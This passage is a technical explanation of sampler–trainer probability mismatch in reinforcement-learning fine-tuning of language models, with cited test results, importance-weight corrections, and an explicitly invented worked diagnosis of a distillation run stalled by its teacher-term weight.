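If the program takes the policy's probabilities from the sampler and the reference's from the trainer, every log-ratio includes any difference in how the two compute probabilities. If that difference is 0.02 nats per token, a policy identical to its reference appears to diverge by 80 nats over 4,000 tokens. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.002, this lowers its reward by 0.16. Logging the KL from the starting model before the first update exposes the error, because it should be zero. Computing both probabilities in the trainer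 corrects each log-ratio, but the tokens still come from the sampler's slightly different distribution.

A mismatch between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities matters more for a reward than for a teacher. Suppose the sampler picks a token 11% of the time, the trainer assigns it a probability of 10%, and every response earns a reward of 1. With raw rewards, the average update raises that token's logit by 0.01 times the learning rate, even though the token had no effect on the reward. The updated model then generates the next samples, so the drift can build up. A teacher's log-ratios shrink to zero as the student matches it, so this effect fades.

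In Yu and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter student, distillation still worked with a gap of 0.184 nats per token but failed at 0.39. REINFORCE, which used raw rewards, failed at about 0.01, and GRPO at about 0.05. With a 4-bit sampler, GRPO's entropy collapsed and its accuracy fell by 15 points, which a team could easily mistake for the effect of a badly chosen β. Yu and colleagues did not test a combined objective, but its reward term has the same weakness, so GRPO's limit is a safer guide than distillation's. Sampling rules can also widen the gap. For example, Fu and colleagues' 90% cut-off can add up to ln(1 ÷ 0.9), or 0.105 nats per token, which may be too much for a run with a reward unless the program corrects for it.

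The usual correction is a capped importance weight, the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. *QaRL* (2026) keeps this weight separate from PPO's own ratio between the new and old policies. Like the token-level weights for stale samples, this weight leaves the preceding text uncorrected, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

Reducing the gap at its source avoids that limitation. For Yu and colleagues' 7B student, storing the first layer's attention data in 16 bits instead of 8 cut the gap from 0.52 to 0.0037. It took 24 minutes on one GPU to check six sampler configurations by rescoring 32 responses from each.

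### A worked diagnosis

In this invented run, a 1.7-billion-parameter student learns mathematics from a checker and an 8-billion-parameter teacher that scores 57% on held-out problems. The teacher term has a weight of β = 0.5.

| Measurement | Step 50 | Step 150 | Step 250 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training reward | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Held-out accuracy | 41% | 54% | 55% |
| KL from teacher, per token | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
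| KL from teacher, per response | 420 | 216 | 200 |
| Entropy | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Response length (tokens) | 2,000 | 2,400 | 2,500 |
| Truncated responses | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Groups with uniform rewards | 30% | 25% | 26% |
| Gradient norm, reward term | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gradient norm, teacher term | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Gradient norm, whole loss | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Sampler–trainer gap | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

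The student has stalled two points below its teacher. Response length, truncation and the sampler–trainer gap are steady. The reward signal is still present, since three-quarters of the groups contain both right and wrong answers and the reward gradient is as strong as it was at step 50. The KL is still 0.08 nats per token, so the student has not matched the teacher.

The combined gradient is much smaller than either the reward gradient or the teacher gradient. The cosine similarity between the two has fallen from +0.38 at step 50 to −0.95 at step 250, so the teacher term, which helped at first, now mostly cancels the reward gradient. In theory, the best policy for this objective earns at least as much task reward as the teacher, but a student this small may be unable to represent that policy.

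Starting from the step-250 checkpoint, one copy of the run continues with only β changed, cut to 0.1, and a second continues at 0.5 for comparison. If the diagnosis is right, the norm of the teacher term should drop immediately to about 0.04, and the norm of the whole gradient should rise to about 0.16. Over the next 50 to 100 updates, the reward should climb above 0.58, the KL from the teacher should increase, and held-out accuracy should rise with the reward, while the comparison copy stays flat.

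If the gradient grows but the reward doesn't, β was not the main obstacle, and the team should test the learning rate next. If the reward rises but held-out accuracy doesn't, the team should restore the old β and check the high-scoring responses for a shortcut.
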